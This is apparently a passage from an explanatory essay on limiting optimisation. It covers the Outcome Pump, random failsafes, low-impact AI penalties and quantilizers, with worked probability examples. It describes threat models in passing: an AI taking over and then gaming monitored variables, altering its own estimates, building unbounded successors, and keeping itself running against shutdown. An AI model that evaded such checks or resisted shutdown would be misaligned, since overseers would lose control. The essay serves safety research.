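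The disasters come from a later piece, "Thiotimoline and the Space Age" (1960), which io9's *The fake chemical compound Isaac Asimov invented to punk science writers* summarises. Researchers link 77,000 measuring devices to extend the interval to as much as a day. The narrator waits for a sample to dissolve, then puts it in a safe and welds the door shut. A series of hurricanes hits New England and brings water to the sample on time. He also imagines a "peace bomb". Enemy agents would run the apparatus until a sample dissolved, seal it in a steel capsule and leave it near a stream, well above the high-water mark. A flood would have to reach it within 24 hours, with winds strong enough to smash the capsule, and the victims would think it was a natural disaster.

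The commenter was right about the safe and the storms, but pouring water to approve a rescue seems to be the commenter's own addition. The closest thing in the 1960 piece is the narrator's suspicion that the Soviet Union uses the chemical to predict whether satellite launches will succeed, rather than to make them succeed.

The commenter also noticed a plot hole, since the most likely way for the sample to get wet is for nobody to lock it up. The agents in the 1960 piece partly avoid this problem by repeating the trial until a sample has dissolved, after which water must come. But the flood follows only if a hurricane is more likely than a bad weld or an agent changing their mind, and it is still far less likely.

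A random failsafe would make the peace bomb very unlikely to work. Thiotimoline with such a failsafe might dissolve at random one time in 10,000, with no water to follow. If a flood capable of smashing the capsule has a natural probability of one in a billion, an agent who sees a sample dissolve and seals it up has only about a one-in-100,000 chance of getting the flood. In nearly all cases, the sample will have dissolved at random and the capsule will stay dry.

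### Harm that the user does not see

Two other readers disagreed about side effects. One imagined a military plane crashing near the fire and its nuclear weapon going off, or a dam bursting a few hundred metres upriver. The flood might carry the mother out alive and even put out the fire, but then destroy a town ten miles downstream. The other replied that small interventions with huge consequences are rare, and that the pump offers at least as many interventions with trivial side effects.

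The earlier formula goes some way towards settling this. The pump multiplies the probability of any harm by

chance of acceptance in runs that contain the harm / A.

If the harm is unrelated to approval, the two chances are equal and the ratio is 1. For example, a dam in another country is no more likely to burst because somebody makes a wish here. If the harm prevents approval, it becomes less likely. If the harm causes approval, the ratio can rise to almost 1/e, which is the case the first reader feared. In that case, the user sees their mother alive on the riverbank and the fire out, knows nothing of the town, and enters the code.

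If such a flood has a natural probability of 10⁻⁹, its probability rises to about 10⁻⁶ in the milder fire, where A is about 10⁻³, and to about 10⁻³ in the worse fire, where A is about 10⁻⁶. The second reader's point therefore holds when ordinary rescues are available, because they make up most of the accepted runs. It fails when the wish is nearly hopeless, which is when people would most want the pump.

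The cap protects people only against harms much rarer than e. A side effect with a natural probability of one in a million that always produced approval could have roughly an even chance of happening in the worse fire. Preventing that would take a larger e, closer supervision of the consequences, or a decision not to make the wish.

### Many wishes

A one-in-1,000 chance of destroying a town may seem acceptable to somebody whose mother is about to die. It looks different over 1,000 such uses, because the chance of at least one flood is then

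1 − (1 − 10⁻³)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Without the pump, the risk over the same 1,000 evenings would have been about one in a million. To keep the total risk of 1,000 uses below 1%, the risk per use must be no more than about one in 100,000. For a flood with a natural probability of 10⁻⁹, that requires an e of about 10⁻⁴. The manufacturer has to set e with all its customers in mind. In the worst case, a million households each making one hopeless wish would produce about a thousand floods, although households in milder fires would add very few.

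Users can also exceed the cap by dividing a wish into parts. For example, suppose two independent lotteries each offer a one-in-a-million chance of winning. If a user asks for both wins in one wish, the natural probability is one in a trillion, and a failsafe of one in a million limits the chance of success to about one in a million. If they wish for each win in a separate run, each wish has about an even chance, so they win both about one time in four. If the failsafe ends a run, they can buy another ticket and try again, as Asimov's agents run their apparatus until a sample dissolves.

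The manufacturer could ration bits over the life of the pump. If 20 bits were divided equally among ten wishes, each wish would get two bits, so e would be one quarter and no event could become more than four times likelier. That would help with a wish for good weather at a wedding, but it would do little for the mother in the worse fire. Alternatively, the pump could treat a series of wishes as one long run with a single draw at the end. This would keep the cap on the series, but no wish would be settled until the last result was in.

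In the comments on his essay, Yudkowsky raised the more serious possibility that a powerful enough Outcome Pump could create more powerful pumps, which could do the same in turn, until trial and error is no longer enough to control them. A cap makes this much harder in a world without other pumps, since the chance of a time machine being assembled by accident is presumably far lower than one in a million. It offers less protection once pumps are common, because the user may not be unlikely to borrow a neighbour's pump with its failsafe disconnected.

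### Harm that appears after approval

The pump's selection stops when the user enters the code. Later events have their ordinary probability, given the situation at that moment. One reader gave the example of a person who moves an arm while making a donation, putting a cell in the path of a cosmic ray that causes cancer ten years later. The pump would not make such an accident more likely unless something about the accident also affected the approval.

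However, many delayed harms are consequences of the approved outcome and become likelier along with it. If one in five people whom firefighters carry out later develops lung trouble, the pump makes both the rescue and the lung trouble about a thousand times likelier in the milder fire. Most users would accept that, but they might not accept an escape route full of asbestos dust. The mother would look well on the pavement, the user would enter the code, and the illness might take decades to appear. In a nearly hopeless fire, the pump could raise the probability of her taking that route by almost the full factor of 1/e.

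Delayed harm can come from likely events. Another reader of the essay had known a group of young merchants who worked for years to revitalise their shopping district. They obtained public money, better lighting, landscaping and a fountain, most of it in the third year. Their landlords then raised the rents, and the merchants had to move out. If they had used an Outcome Pump, they would have entered the code while they were pleased with the fountain, before the rents rose. A cap on improbability would not have helped, because the rent increase was a likely consequence of their success. They needed a later deadline or advice from somebody who understood commercial leases.

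### When the random source fails

A failsafe that acts once in a million runs is hard to test. A working source has about a 5% chance of producing no acceptance in three million draws, so a tester would need at least that many draws to be fairly confident that the source wasn't dead. Testing the twenty coins separately is much easier and worth doing carefully. If each coin landed heads 40% of the time instead of 50%, e would fall to about one in 91 million. The cap would loosen by a factor of about 87, and false approvals would again account for nearly half of accepted runs in the worse fire.

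If the source sometimes jams and never accepts, the effect on the cap depends on when it jams. If it jams at random during 1% of runs, the overall chance of acceptance is still at least 0.99e, so the cap rises only from 1 million to about 1.01 million. But if it jammed before the moment to which time resets, it is jammed in every run and there is no cap. A computer program that generates seemingly random numbers from a fixed starting value would have the same defect, because it would produce the same numbers after each reset and fail to accept every time.

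A fault that makes the source wrongly accept can be harmful if heat can cause it, whereas a fault independent of events only makes the pump weaker. Suppose that in the worse fire an explosion has a natural probability of one in 10,000, and that one explosion in ten short-circuits the source so that it signals acceptance. The probability of an explosion that causes acceptance is then 10⁻⁵, ten times that of the failsafe itself, so explosions make up about 91% of accepted runs. This makes an explosion roughly 9,000 times more likely than it would naturally be, which is well within a cap of a million.

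The designer could make such a fault much rarer by having the source send its own ten-digit code when it accepts a run, since a short circuit is very unlikely to produce the right digits. They could also use three sources in different places, each with a third of the total probability, and let any one of them end the run. If a blast disabled one, the other two would still provide a cap of 1.5 million.

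## Improbable by which measure

Anything is improbable if someone describes it in enough detail. If a person tosses a fair coin 100 times, each possible sequence of results has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. A machine that had to prevent every outcome less likely than one in a million would have to prevent all of these sequences, which would mean stopping the person from finishing the tosses.

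The designer could describe outcomes more coarsely. "Between 40 and 60 heads" has a probability of about 96%, so it would pass. But the same coin tosses would then be permitted under one description and forbidden under another. Counting bits of optimisation avoids this problem, but it requires a ranking of outcomes, which the user of an Outcome Pump struggles to supply.

An improbability cap compares the probability of an outcome with the machine at work to its probability under the reference distribution, so it doesn't require ranking the outcomes. Suppose a fair coin is tossed 100 times. If the machine leaves the coin alone, every sequence has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ either way, and the ratio is 1. If it makes the first toss land heads, half the sequences become twice as likely. If it forces one particular sequence, the ratio for that sequence is 2¹⁰⁰, which any sensible cap rules out.

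The level of detail at which outcomes are described still matters. Suppose the machine forces 100 coin flips into a sequence with exactly 50 heads that spells out a message in binary code. The probability of "between 40 and 60 heads" rises only from 96% to 100%, so a check at that level would detect almost no change. A cap on detailed outcomes also limits the broad events they make up, but the reverse isn't true.

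The ratio also depends on whose probabilities go into it. Suppose the user puts the chance of a gas explosion at one in 10,000, but a leak under the pavement has raised the real chance to one in 20. A pump that makes the explosion certain makes it 20 times as likely as it really was and 10,000 times as likely as the user thought. A cap of 1,000 forbids this if the ratio uses the user's estimate but allows it if the ratio uses the real chance, which is the only version the random failsafe enforces.

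### The argument that no wish is safe

Much of the dispute over the Outcome Pump depends on this choice of probabilities. Yudkowsky divides genies into those that one can safely ask to do what one should wish for, those for which no wish is safe, and those that are not very powerful or intelligent. He puts the pump in the second group.

1. Whether an outcome is acceptable depends on a great many values.
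2. A wish mentions only a few of them.
3. The pump is indifferent to the rest.
4. So it may fulfil the wish by a route that the user would find terrible.

Most of the essay's examples support the first premise. A wormhole that dropped the mother on a desert island would be better than her death but worse than having her home. If she had a terminal illness and 18 months to live, that might change what the user would give up to save her. Yudkowsky adds that nobody can predict which values will matter for a given way of granting a wish, especially when the wish reaches beyond one building. He considers a genie safe only if it shares the user's whole morality, in which case the user would not need to make a wish.

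The first three premises seem right, but the last step has a problem. An indifferent device does not search for terrible routes, because it leaves the relative odds unchanged among outcomes it accepts equally. The step from "may" to "no wish is safe" works only if terrible routes are fairly common among those that fulfil the wish.

Thomas Kwa, a commenter, argued that only wishes with a very low prior probability are unsafe, and denied that escaping a burning building is one of them. People get out of burning buildings far more often than buildings explode and hurl them out, so the pump will produce the explosion only if the reset function strongly favours it. Even a 99% reset probability for failure would not be enough, he wrote, unless the building was already likely to explode.

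He gave two reset functions to show the difference. The first never resets if the mother is more than 100 metres away after 20 minutes, and otherwise resets with probability 0.999. Suppose that without the pump she has a 2% chance of a rescue that takes her that far, and a one-in-100,000 chance of an explosion that throws her that far. With the pump, the chance of the rescue rises to about 95% and the chance of the explosion to about one in 2,100. In most of the remaining cases, she is still within 100 metres.

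Kwa's second function allows only five seconds and raises the reset probability for failure to 0.999999. No firefighter can carry anyone 100 metres in five seconds. If a suitable explosion has a one-in-ten-million chance of occurring in that time, the pump raises that chance to about 9%. In the other 91% of cases nothing unusual happens, because the function still accepts failure one time in a million, which acts as a built-in failsafe.

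Kwa's objection does not undermine the story, because the user there chose a function that rewards distance without limit, but it does weaken the general claim. A wish for something that happens fairly often, with a reasonable deadline and no reward for excess, will usually come true in one of the usual ways. This offers limited reassurance, because people have least need of an Outcome Pump for such wishes.

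### What the pump samples from

Oliver Habryka disagreed with Kwa in the comments. He pointed out that the Open-Source Wish Project assumes a genie that looks for malicious readings of a wish. He also thought that Yudkowsky had not said how the pump chooses among routes. It might favour routes that move the least matter or use the least energy, or it might have complicated alien preferences.

A commenter called Richard answered that the pump can't be malicious, because it only reruns events until the outcome satisfies the condition. That amounts to sampling from some prior distribution, which might not be as bad as a malicious genie. Kwa made the same point by citing the text, which describes the pump as not sentient but still concludes that no wish is safe.

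Habryka reread the essay and conceded that it does specify the mechanism, but he argued that the mechanism would not sample from anyone's expectations. In a world where the present completely determines the future, rerunning events from the same starting point would always give the same result, so the pump must rely on quantum uncertainty, the randomness in events such as radioactive decay. His best guess was that the result would be close to moving particles the smallest distance needed to fulfil the wish. He thought this would favour an explosion over a fire engine arriving early, because the early arrival would require much less likely quantum events.

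The two positions give different probabilities when 100 fires look the same to their users but firefighters will arrive in time at only one. Every user should give a rescue a probability of 1%. But if the crew's arrival depends on facts already fixed when the user presses Enter, such as whether a neighbour has phoned the station, the physical chance of a rescue is close to 1 in one fire and close to 0 in the other 99. In those 99, a pump that keeps replaying the same starting point has to wait for an extraordinary accident among the atoms. If such an accident produces a rescue with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and an explosion with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, the explosion is 100,000 times likelier, although the user would have thought the rescue more likely.

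A random failsafe of one in a million would end almost all of those runs harmlessly, provided that its draw also varies from replay to replay. Coin tosses might repeat, as a program's seemingly random numbers do, if the state of the user's hand at the moment of the wish determines how the coins land. A detector that counts radioactive decays would be safer.

Richard, the reader who expected corrupted sensors rather than an explosion, accepted Habryka's point about expectations but doubted that tiny physical changes favour explosions. He thought the changes might equally act on the firefighters' brains, so that they decide to come earlier, or on the mother's brain, so that she jumps. Habryka thought brains were too redundant for this, since changing a decision would mean moving a lot of matter. Another commenter replied that a neuron is still very small compared with a hole in a gas pipe,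 and that escaping gas is hard to direct. Habryka said he meant something subtler than a hole, such as tiny spots of heat that set off a chain reaction.

None of them could calculate which of these is easiest, and the answer probably depends on the building. If the basement were full of TNT, for example, Habryka would be right.

Another commenter thought that the aliens in the essay ruled out the quantum reading, since no replay that began with the wish could have sent them on their thousand-year journey. The pump can't be using the user's expectations either, because the user never thought of the gas main. The commenter concluded that the pump works by magic and samples from the probabilities the user ought to assign, given what they have seen. On that reading, Kwa's figures for rescues and explosions are the right ones to use.

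### What would settle the dispute

By the end, Kwa and Habryka disagreed less. Kwa agreed that the pump does not use the user's own probabilities. He also allowed that the building might explode after all if quantum randomness has so little influence over five minutes that the pump has to select extremely hard. Habryka guessed that events would go roughly as Yudkowsky described, but said that he couldn't prove it and didn't trust his own reasoning about such small probabilities. On both views, the danger depends on how improbable the wish is, given the exact state of the world when the user makes it.

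The missing fact is therefore how much events on the scale of a fire engine vary by pure chance over a few minutes. In *Will quantum randomness affect the 2028 election?*, Kwa (2024) asked readers a larger version of this question, namely whether someone who knew everything about the present except the results of future quantum events could predict the winner of that election with more than 99.9% confidence. Kwa thought not, because chaotic systems magnify tiny disturbances. He estimated that a disturbance in the weather doubles about every four days, and that almost every child under three in 2028 would have different genes. Habryka thought enough large-scale patterns would survive for such a forecaster to succeed.

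Most of the detailed answers favoured Kwa. One reader estimated that two inches of rain on a single Florida county in 2000 would have cost George W. Bush a net 634 votes. Bush won the state, and with it the presidency, by 537. Steven Byrnes reasoned that if an election has a 10% chance of being close, and rerunning the quantum events has a 1% chance of changing a close result, the overall chance of a different result is already 0.1%. His own guess was between 1% and 10%.

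Chaos has much more time to amplify small disturbances before an election four years away than during a fire. At Kwa's rate, a disturbance in the weather would grow by only about 0.25 per cent in 20 minutes. Flames and smoke are probably much more sensitive than the weather, but a fire engine need not be.

Kwa's other question, *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?* (2024), was about a system with no people in it. A box one metre across contains one mole of argon (about 6 × 10²³ atoms) at room temperature, and somebody moves one atom by an angstrom (a ten-billionth of a metre). Kwa asked whether a forecaster who knows everything except the direction of that move could predict which half of the box would hold more atoms 20 seconds later. Kwa expected the forecaster to be right less than 51% of the time, and Habryka expected more than 99.999%.

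One reply to the gas question used a published estimate of how fast such disturbances grow and found that this one would reach its maximum in about a tenth of a second. Habryka hoped to rely on standing pressure waves, which involve so many atoms that moving one hardly affects them. Another reader thought that a wave of 300 cycles a second might have a Q factor, a measure of how slowly a vibration dies away, in the thousands. With a Q of 3,000, the wave would keep about 0.2% of its initial amplitude after 20 seconds, which would barely improve on a guess. The readers did not agree on an answer, but these estimates favour Kwa.

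Even so, people correct disturbances, unlike gas. As one reader of the election question put it, someone can nudge a plank in a builder's pile and the plank will still end up in its place in the house. A fire crew that trips on the stairs still gets to the engine. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) suggests that chaos makes some things about human brains unpredictable, even to an arbitrarily intelligent forecaster. If that includes a dispatcher's decisions over a few minutes, the pump can more easily bring about ordinary rescues, but also mistakes by the person holding the keypad.

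### Choosing a reference distribution

Richard also concluded that if someone builds a machine that samples from a bizarre, inhuman distribution and gets bizarre results, the fault lies more in the machine's sampling than in the wish. Habryka said this was roughly how he read the essay, since physics itself is such a distribution. Richard left open how far the same is true of neural networks. Habryka guessed that a mature artificial general intelligence would optimise in quite bizarre ways, while Kwa wrote that if future AIs are unsafe, it will be because they apply too much optimisation.

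Dividing the problem this way helps because a designer who can't write a complete wish may still be able to choose what the machine samples from, or at least the baseline for a cap.

| Reference distribution | What a cap would hold down | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person's expectations | Events that would astonish that person | The person has no estimate for events they never thought of |
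| Physical chance | Events that almost never follow from the present state of the world | Nobody can calculate it, and a strange accident may be likelier than a rescue |
| Human behaviour | Actions that people hardly ever take | It covers only systems that choose actions, and people sometimes do terrible things |
| The world with the machine never switched on | Changes that reveal the machine's influence | Somebody has to decide which changes count |

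A person's expectations are the easiest measure to obtain, but they mix chance with ignorance. If the user doesn't know about the leaking gas main, a cap based on their estimates could forbid a natural explosion, and if they are badly misinformed, it could allow an unnatural one. Physical chance has no such errors. The failsafe can also enforce a cap on it without anyone calculating the probabilities, but the user then doesn't know what the cap permits.

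Measuring improbability against human behaviour would rule out many of the pump's stranger routes, because people hardly ever try to rescue someone with an explosion. But the pump doesn't take actions that could be compared with human ones, so this measure is better suited to agents, such as quantilizers, which already use it.

### The world without the machine

The last row of the table has the most detailed proposal behind it. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from goals that become dangerous in the hands of a powerful AI. An instruction to filter spam, for example, is compatible with shutting down the internet. Rather than list everything the AI must not do, they give it the goal

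U = u − μR.

Here u is the score for the task, R is a penalty for the AI's impact on the world, and μ determines how heavily the penalty counts. The penalty has no upper limit, but u has one that is fairly easy to approach, so the AI can't make up for a huge impact by doing the task ever better.

Armstrong and Levinstein measure an AI's impact by comparing the world in which it is on with the one in which it never came on. In their proposal, the signal that starts the AI passes through a wire and some unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. This gives the AI a definite, though unlikely, alternative to reason about. They also suggest keeping the AI in a sealed box, mainly so that people outside can't tell whether it is running. If people could tell, their reaction would count as impact.

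This comparison fails when worlds are described atom by atom. Each such world either contains the running AI or doesn't, so any world that is possible with the AI on has zero probability with it off. The ratio of the two probabilities is then infinite, and a cap on it would forbid the AI from existing. KL divergence, an average measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, becomes infinite for the same reason.

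Armstrong and Levinstein group together worlds that agree on a long list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They want millions or billions of these, chosen so that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. The list could include the whole county's electricity use, but not the AI's own. Nobody has to measure the variables, since the AI only estimates their probabilities in each case.

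The measure should not count accidental effects that the AI could not have predicted, even large ones. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who chooses Alice over Bob partly because of the apricots in it, and Alice wins by that one vote. The AI changed the result, but the odds of each candidate winning, judged in advance, were the same whether the AI was on or off.

The first formula for R takes the largest difference, over all groups of worlds, between the probability with the AI on and the probability with it off. Used literally with many variables, this formula can barely register a large interference. If the variables are 100 fair coins, an AI that forces the first 80 to land heads raises the probability of some sequences from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻²⁰. The ratio of 2⁸⁰ reveals the interference, as would the sum of the differences over all sequences, but the largest single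 difference is only about one in a million.

Another of their measures does use ratios. If a person lived in London in the 19th century and no trace of them remains, Armstrong and Levinstein say, their impact was probably very low. They imagine an ideal reasoner who receives randomly chosen data about the world some decades after the AI's start, and ask what share of the data it needs before one hypothesis, on or off, is expected to be more than ten times as probable as the other makes the data. An AI that has reorganised the planet would give itself away almost immediately. (As they write it, R is this share, which rises as the AI becomes harder to detect, so the penalty would need to run the other way.)

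### Letting a useful effect through

An AI with no detectable effect is not much use. One way to look for a useful setting is to start with a very large μ, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it step by step. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might do nothing for a million steps and then something dangerous on the next. There may be no setting at which the AI acts safely, because news that it had done anything could affect economic policy or the future of AI research.

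One proposal is to exempt a chosen effect from the penalty. For example, the AI might send a message, and a random generator would produce one if the AI were off. The penalty then compares only worlds with the same message, so it still discourages the AI from acting in any other way, but it does not make the message safe.

A more careful version exempts a later announcement of success. Suppose the AI picks one of 1,000 stocks, or a random process picks one if the AI is off. If the chosen stock beats all the others, its owners announce that the advice was good. Without the AI, the probability of this announcement is one in 1,000. The AI may make it much more likely, but the world that follows has to resemble one in which the owners were merely lucky. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump", and it closely resembles an Outcome Pump with an approval signal. Raising the probability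 from one in 1,000 to near certainty takes about 10 bits.

They also want the announcement to be reasonably likely without the AI, and the two earlier fires show why. In the milder fire, the lucky world that the AI has to resemble is nearly always one with an ordinary rescue. In the worse fire, it is usually one where a confused user has made a mistake, and an AI that reproduced that world would leave the mother inside.

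For a task that is bound to change the world, such as deflecting an asteroid, Armstrong and Levinstein divide the work between two AIs. One calculates the horizontal coordinate for a laser and the other calculates the vertical. Each considers only the case in which the other is off, where the laser will miss and its answer will have little impact. When both are on, the laser hits the asteroid. The arrangement fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other working, because each would have to explain away evidence that the other is on.

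### Known loopholes

A sufficiently powerful AI could take over the world and then set the listed variables to any values it liked. The designers therefore have to choose a list that penalises the takeover itself, and the AI may find a path to takeover that they missed.

The penalty also depends on the AI's probability estimates. If the AI changes the part of itself that produces them, R may no longer measure what its designers intended. Armstrong and Levinstein are not fully reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact would preserve that commitment in any later version. A careless definition might, for instance, refer to the output of a particular box in the room, and someone or something could alter the box. They add that R is not a utility function (a fixed score for each possible world), and that agents tend to change any goal that isn't one.

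Several low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. The two AIs with the laser do this on purpose, but others might do it by accident. Making each AI indifferent to what the others do would deal with this case, though Armstrong and Levinstein describe it as a patch. They would prefer a proof that no further problems exist, because people stop patching when they run out of objections, even though the design may still be unsafe.

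## Quantilizers: choosing at random among the better actions

An AI with a low-impact goal still looks for the action that scores best under that goal, so it may exploit any gap in the list of variables. *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016), by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposes limiting the search itself. The agent it describes picks at random from the better actions in a reference distribution instead of taking the best action it can find. MIRI's summary of the paper gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A maximiser would crash the market if that paid best. A quantilizer probably wouldn't, because traders rarely do such things.

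### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a score for each action, usually its expected utility, and a reference distribution, such as the probability that a person in the same position would take each action. It also needs a fraction q between 0 and 1. It then chooses an action in three steps.

1. It ranks the actions by score.
2. Starting with the best, it keeps actions until their reference probabilities add up to q.
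3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their reference probabilities.

With q = 1, a quantilizer samples from the reference distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser that can choose any action with nonzero probability, however small, under that distribution.

Several actions may tie at the cut-off. Alexander Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and the related paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) give a formula that divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their reference probabilities. Suppose q is 0.2, the best action has a reference probability of 0.05, and two actions with reference probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 tie for second place. The quantilizer takes the best action 25% of the time (0.05/0.2). The other 75% is split one to three between the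 tied actions, giving 18.75% and 56.25%.

The third step uses probabilities, not the number of actions. A commenter on the forum post *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* asked whether a superintelligence could generate thousands of trivial variations on a dangerous action, so that one of them was likely to come up. This wouldn't work if the reference distribution were based on human behaviour, because the variations would only divide up the small probability that people would take any such action. It would work if the distribution gave every action the same weight.

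### The bound on hidden costs

Let P(x) be the reference probability of an action x, and Q(x) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Let c(x) be the action's hidden cost, meaning any harm that the score leaves out, which can be zero but not negative. The quantilizer takes each action it has kept with probability P(x)/q, or less at the cut-off, and never takes the others. So Q(x) ≤ P(x)/q for every action. Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all actions gives

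ΣQ(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) × ΣP(x)c(x).

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the reference distribution. The random failsafe has the same bound for outcomes, with e in place of q. If a trader's plans cause an average of $20 in damage that the score ignores, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most $200 on average, and one with q = 0.01 at most $2,000. The bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which plans do the damage.

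Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in a certain sense. According to a commenter's paraphrase of the theorem on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers*, if the designer knows only that the expected cost under the reference distribution is within some bound, no other rule achieves a higher expected score under the same limit on worst-case expected cost.

Suppose a rule takes one action t times as often as it occurs under the reference distribution. If that action carries the entire hidden cost, which the designer can't rule out, the rule's expected cost is t times that of the reference distribution. To keep this factor to at most 1/q, the rule can't give any action x a probability above P(x)/q, where P(x) is its probability under the reference distribution. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within these limits by giving the best action the highest probability allowed, then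 the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

This argument counts against any method that picks a single rare action. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers algorithms that choose the action with the best weighted sum of score and similarity to human demonstrations. When the possible actions form a continuum, each one has a reference probability of zero, so the hidden harm from such an algorithm has no limit.

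The theorem assumes that the designer doesn't know which actions have a high cost. One commenter suggested choosing between the 85th and 95th percentiles instead of from the top 10%, since the most extreme actions might be the worst. This has the same worst-case bound but a lower average score, so it makes sense only if the designer has reason to believe that disasters are concentrated in the top 5%. That may often be true, but it is information the theorem assumes the designer lacks.

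### A worked example

Suppose that one in 1,000 of a trader's plans is excellent, and one in a million is a disaster that crashes the market. Plans are scored only on profit. Causing a crash is so profitable that every disastrous plan scores higher than every excellent one, and the excellent plans score higher than the ordinary ones.

| q | Ordinary plan | Excellent plan | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
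| 1 (imitation) | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| 0.01 | 90% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.00001 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.000001 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With q = 0.01, the risk of disaster is 1 in 10,000, the maximum under the bound, because every disaster scores in the top 1%. If only a tenth of disasters scored in the top 1%, the risk would be 1 in 100,000. If disasters were no more common in the top 1% than elsewhere, the risk would stay at 1 in a million.

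A designer who watched only profits would keep lowering q, since average profit rises all the way to the last row. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, describes this setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while increasing risk, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. Testing may not give much warning. At q = 0.0001, a designer who tried the system 20 times would have an 82% chance of seeing no disaster, and might well lower q further.

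### Bad reference distributions and rare successes

*Embedded Agency* compares quantilization to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. A random choice is very likely safe, even if nobody can guarantee that any particular apple is good. But if one apple in 100 is rotten, and the rotten ones look the best, a choice from the best-looking 1% is always rotten. So q needs to be much larger than the share of disasters in the reference distribution. MIRI adds that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If a trader's routine plans already put millions of dollars at risk, a guarantee of no more than ten times as much damage offers little protection.

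Useful actions may also be rarer than harmful ones that score equally well. Suppose one in a billion of a researcher's plans would cure cancer, and one in ten million would reduce cancer rates in a perverse way, such as MIRI's example of increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. There are then 100 perverse plans for each cure, whatever the value of q. With a large q, the quantilizer mostly chooses ordinary research, and with a small q it mostly chooses perverse plans. The user of an Outcome Pump faces the same choice in the worse of the two fires.

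### Many decisions in a row

The cost bound covers a single choice, and Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose an AI trades for ten days and picks each day's trade with q = 0.1. One in ten of the trades people make adds to a dangerous position, and the market crashes only if somebody makes such a trade on all ten days. A person choosing independently each day would do this with probability 10⁻¹⁰. If these trades score best, the quantilizer makes one every day and the crash is certain, because it is ten times as likely as a person to make such a trade each day, which multiplies the probability of a crash by 10¹⁰ over ten days.

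Harms that add up from day to day don't cause this problem, since the total stays within ten times the reference total. For harms that take several steps, the AI could choose a complete ten-day plan at once, including its responses to events. With q = 0.1, the probability of the crash would then be at most 10⁻⁹. But the AI would also lose much of its skill. A person would make a top-tenth trade on all ten days as rarely as they would cause the crash, so a plan from the top 10% of ten-day plans will contain many mediocre trades.

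When a problem has a finite number of states and the cost adds up state by state, a computer can efficiently find the best plan under such a cap by solving a linear programme. The difficulty is in describing the world that way.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) presents a quantilizing agent for problems in which the reward signal may be wrong. According to Carey, the analysis covers ergodic problems, where an agent can always return to states it has left. Because no mistake is permanent in such problems, the results have little bearing on irreversible disasters. The paper also leaves open whether an agent could adjust its own threshold as it gains experience, instead of having a designer set it.

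### Power and successors

Most goals give a maximiser a reason to gain power, because power helps achieve them. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would be less likely to seize resources if doing so is bizarre under its reference distribution. Turner's thesis discusses quantilization in an appendix on retargetable functions, which are decision rules whose choices somebody can redirect by changing the goal. Without MIRI's condition, a quantilizer may still tend towards power. Suppose that 990 out of 1,000 possible plans keep the AI running, ten let people shut it down, and the reference distribution gives them all equal weight. Averaged over every possible ranking of the plans, the quantilizer keeps itself running 99% of the time, as a maximiser would, whatever the value of q.

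Suppose the reference distribution comes from people who would resist a shutdown one time in a million. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer resists at most one time in 10,000, whatever its goal.

An AI that settles for a good-enough result might also get that result by building a maximiser. The cap keeps this unlikely, provided that people in the same position would hardly ever do it, but it doesn't limit what a maximiser does once built. *Embedded Agency* also notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. Engineers often rewrite software, so a reference distribution based on engineers' behaviour wouldn't make such changes rare.

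### Building one

The obvious way to build a quantilizer is by sampling. A commenter on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* suggested starting with a language model or some other imitator of people that the designer considers safe. The designer draws actions from it, scores them to estimate the cut-off, and rejects any that fall below it. Getting one acceptable action takes about 100 draws when q = 0.01 and about a million when q is one in a million, and scoring that many may take too much time or computation.

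The designer could also draw a fixed number of actions, say 10,000, and choose at random among the best 100. A given action turns up 10,000 × P(x) times on average, and each copy has at most a one-in-100 chance of selection, so the action's probability of being chosen is at most 100 × P(x). This is the same cap as before, and it holds even though the designer only estimates the cut-off. The commenter's simpler suggestion, to draw N actions and take the best, caps the probability at N × P(x). With 100 draws it is as safe in the worst case as q = 0.01, but there is a 37% chance that no draw is in the true top 1%.

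These caps depend on how often the imitator would choose a disaster, not on how often the people it imitates would. Another commenter pointed out that language models learn from a lot of fiction, which can distort their predictions of what people do. If people choose a disaster one time in a million but the model does so one time in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cause a disaster one time in 100. A very accurate imitator has a different drawback, because when it can predict a person's action almost with certainty, the small probabilities it gives to other actions may reflect its own errors more than any real alternatives the person had.

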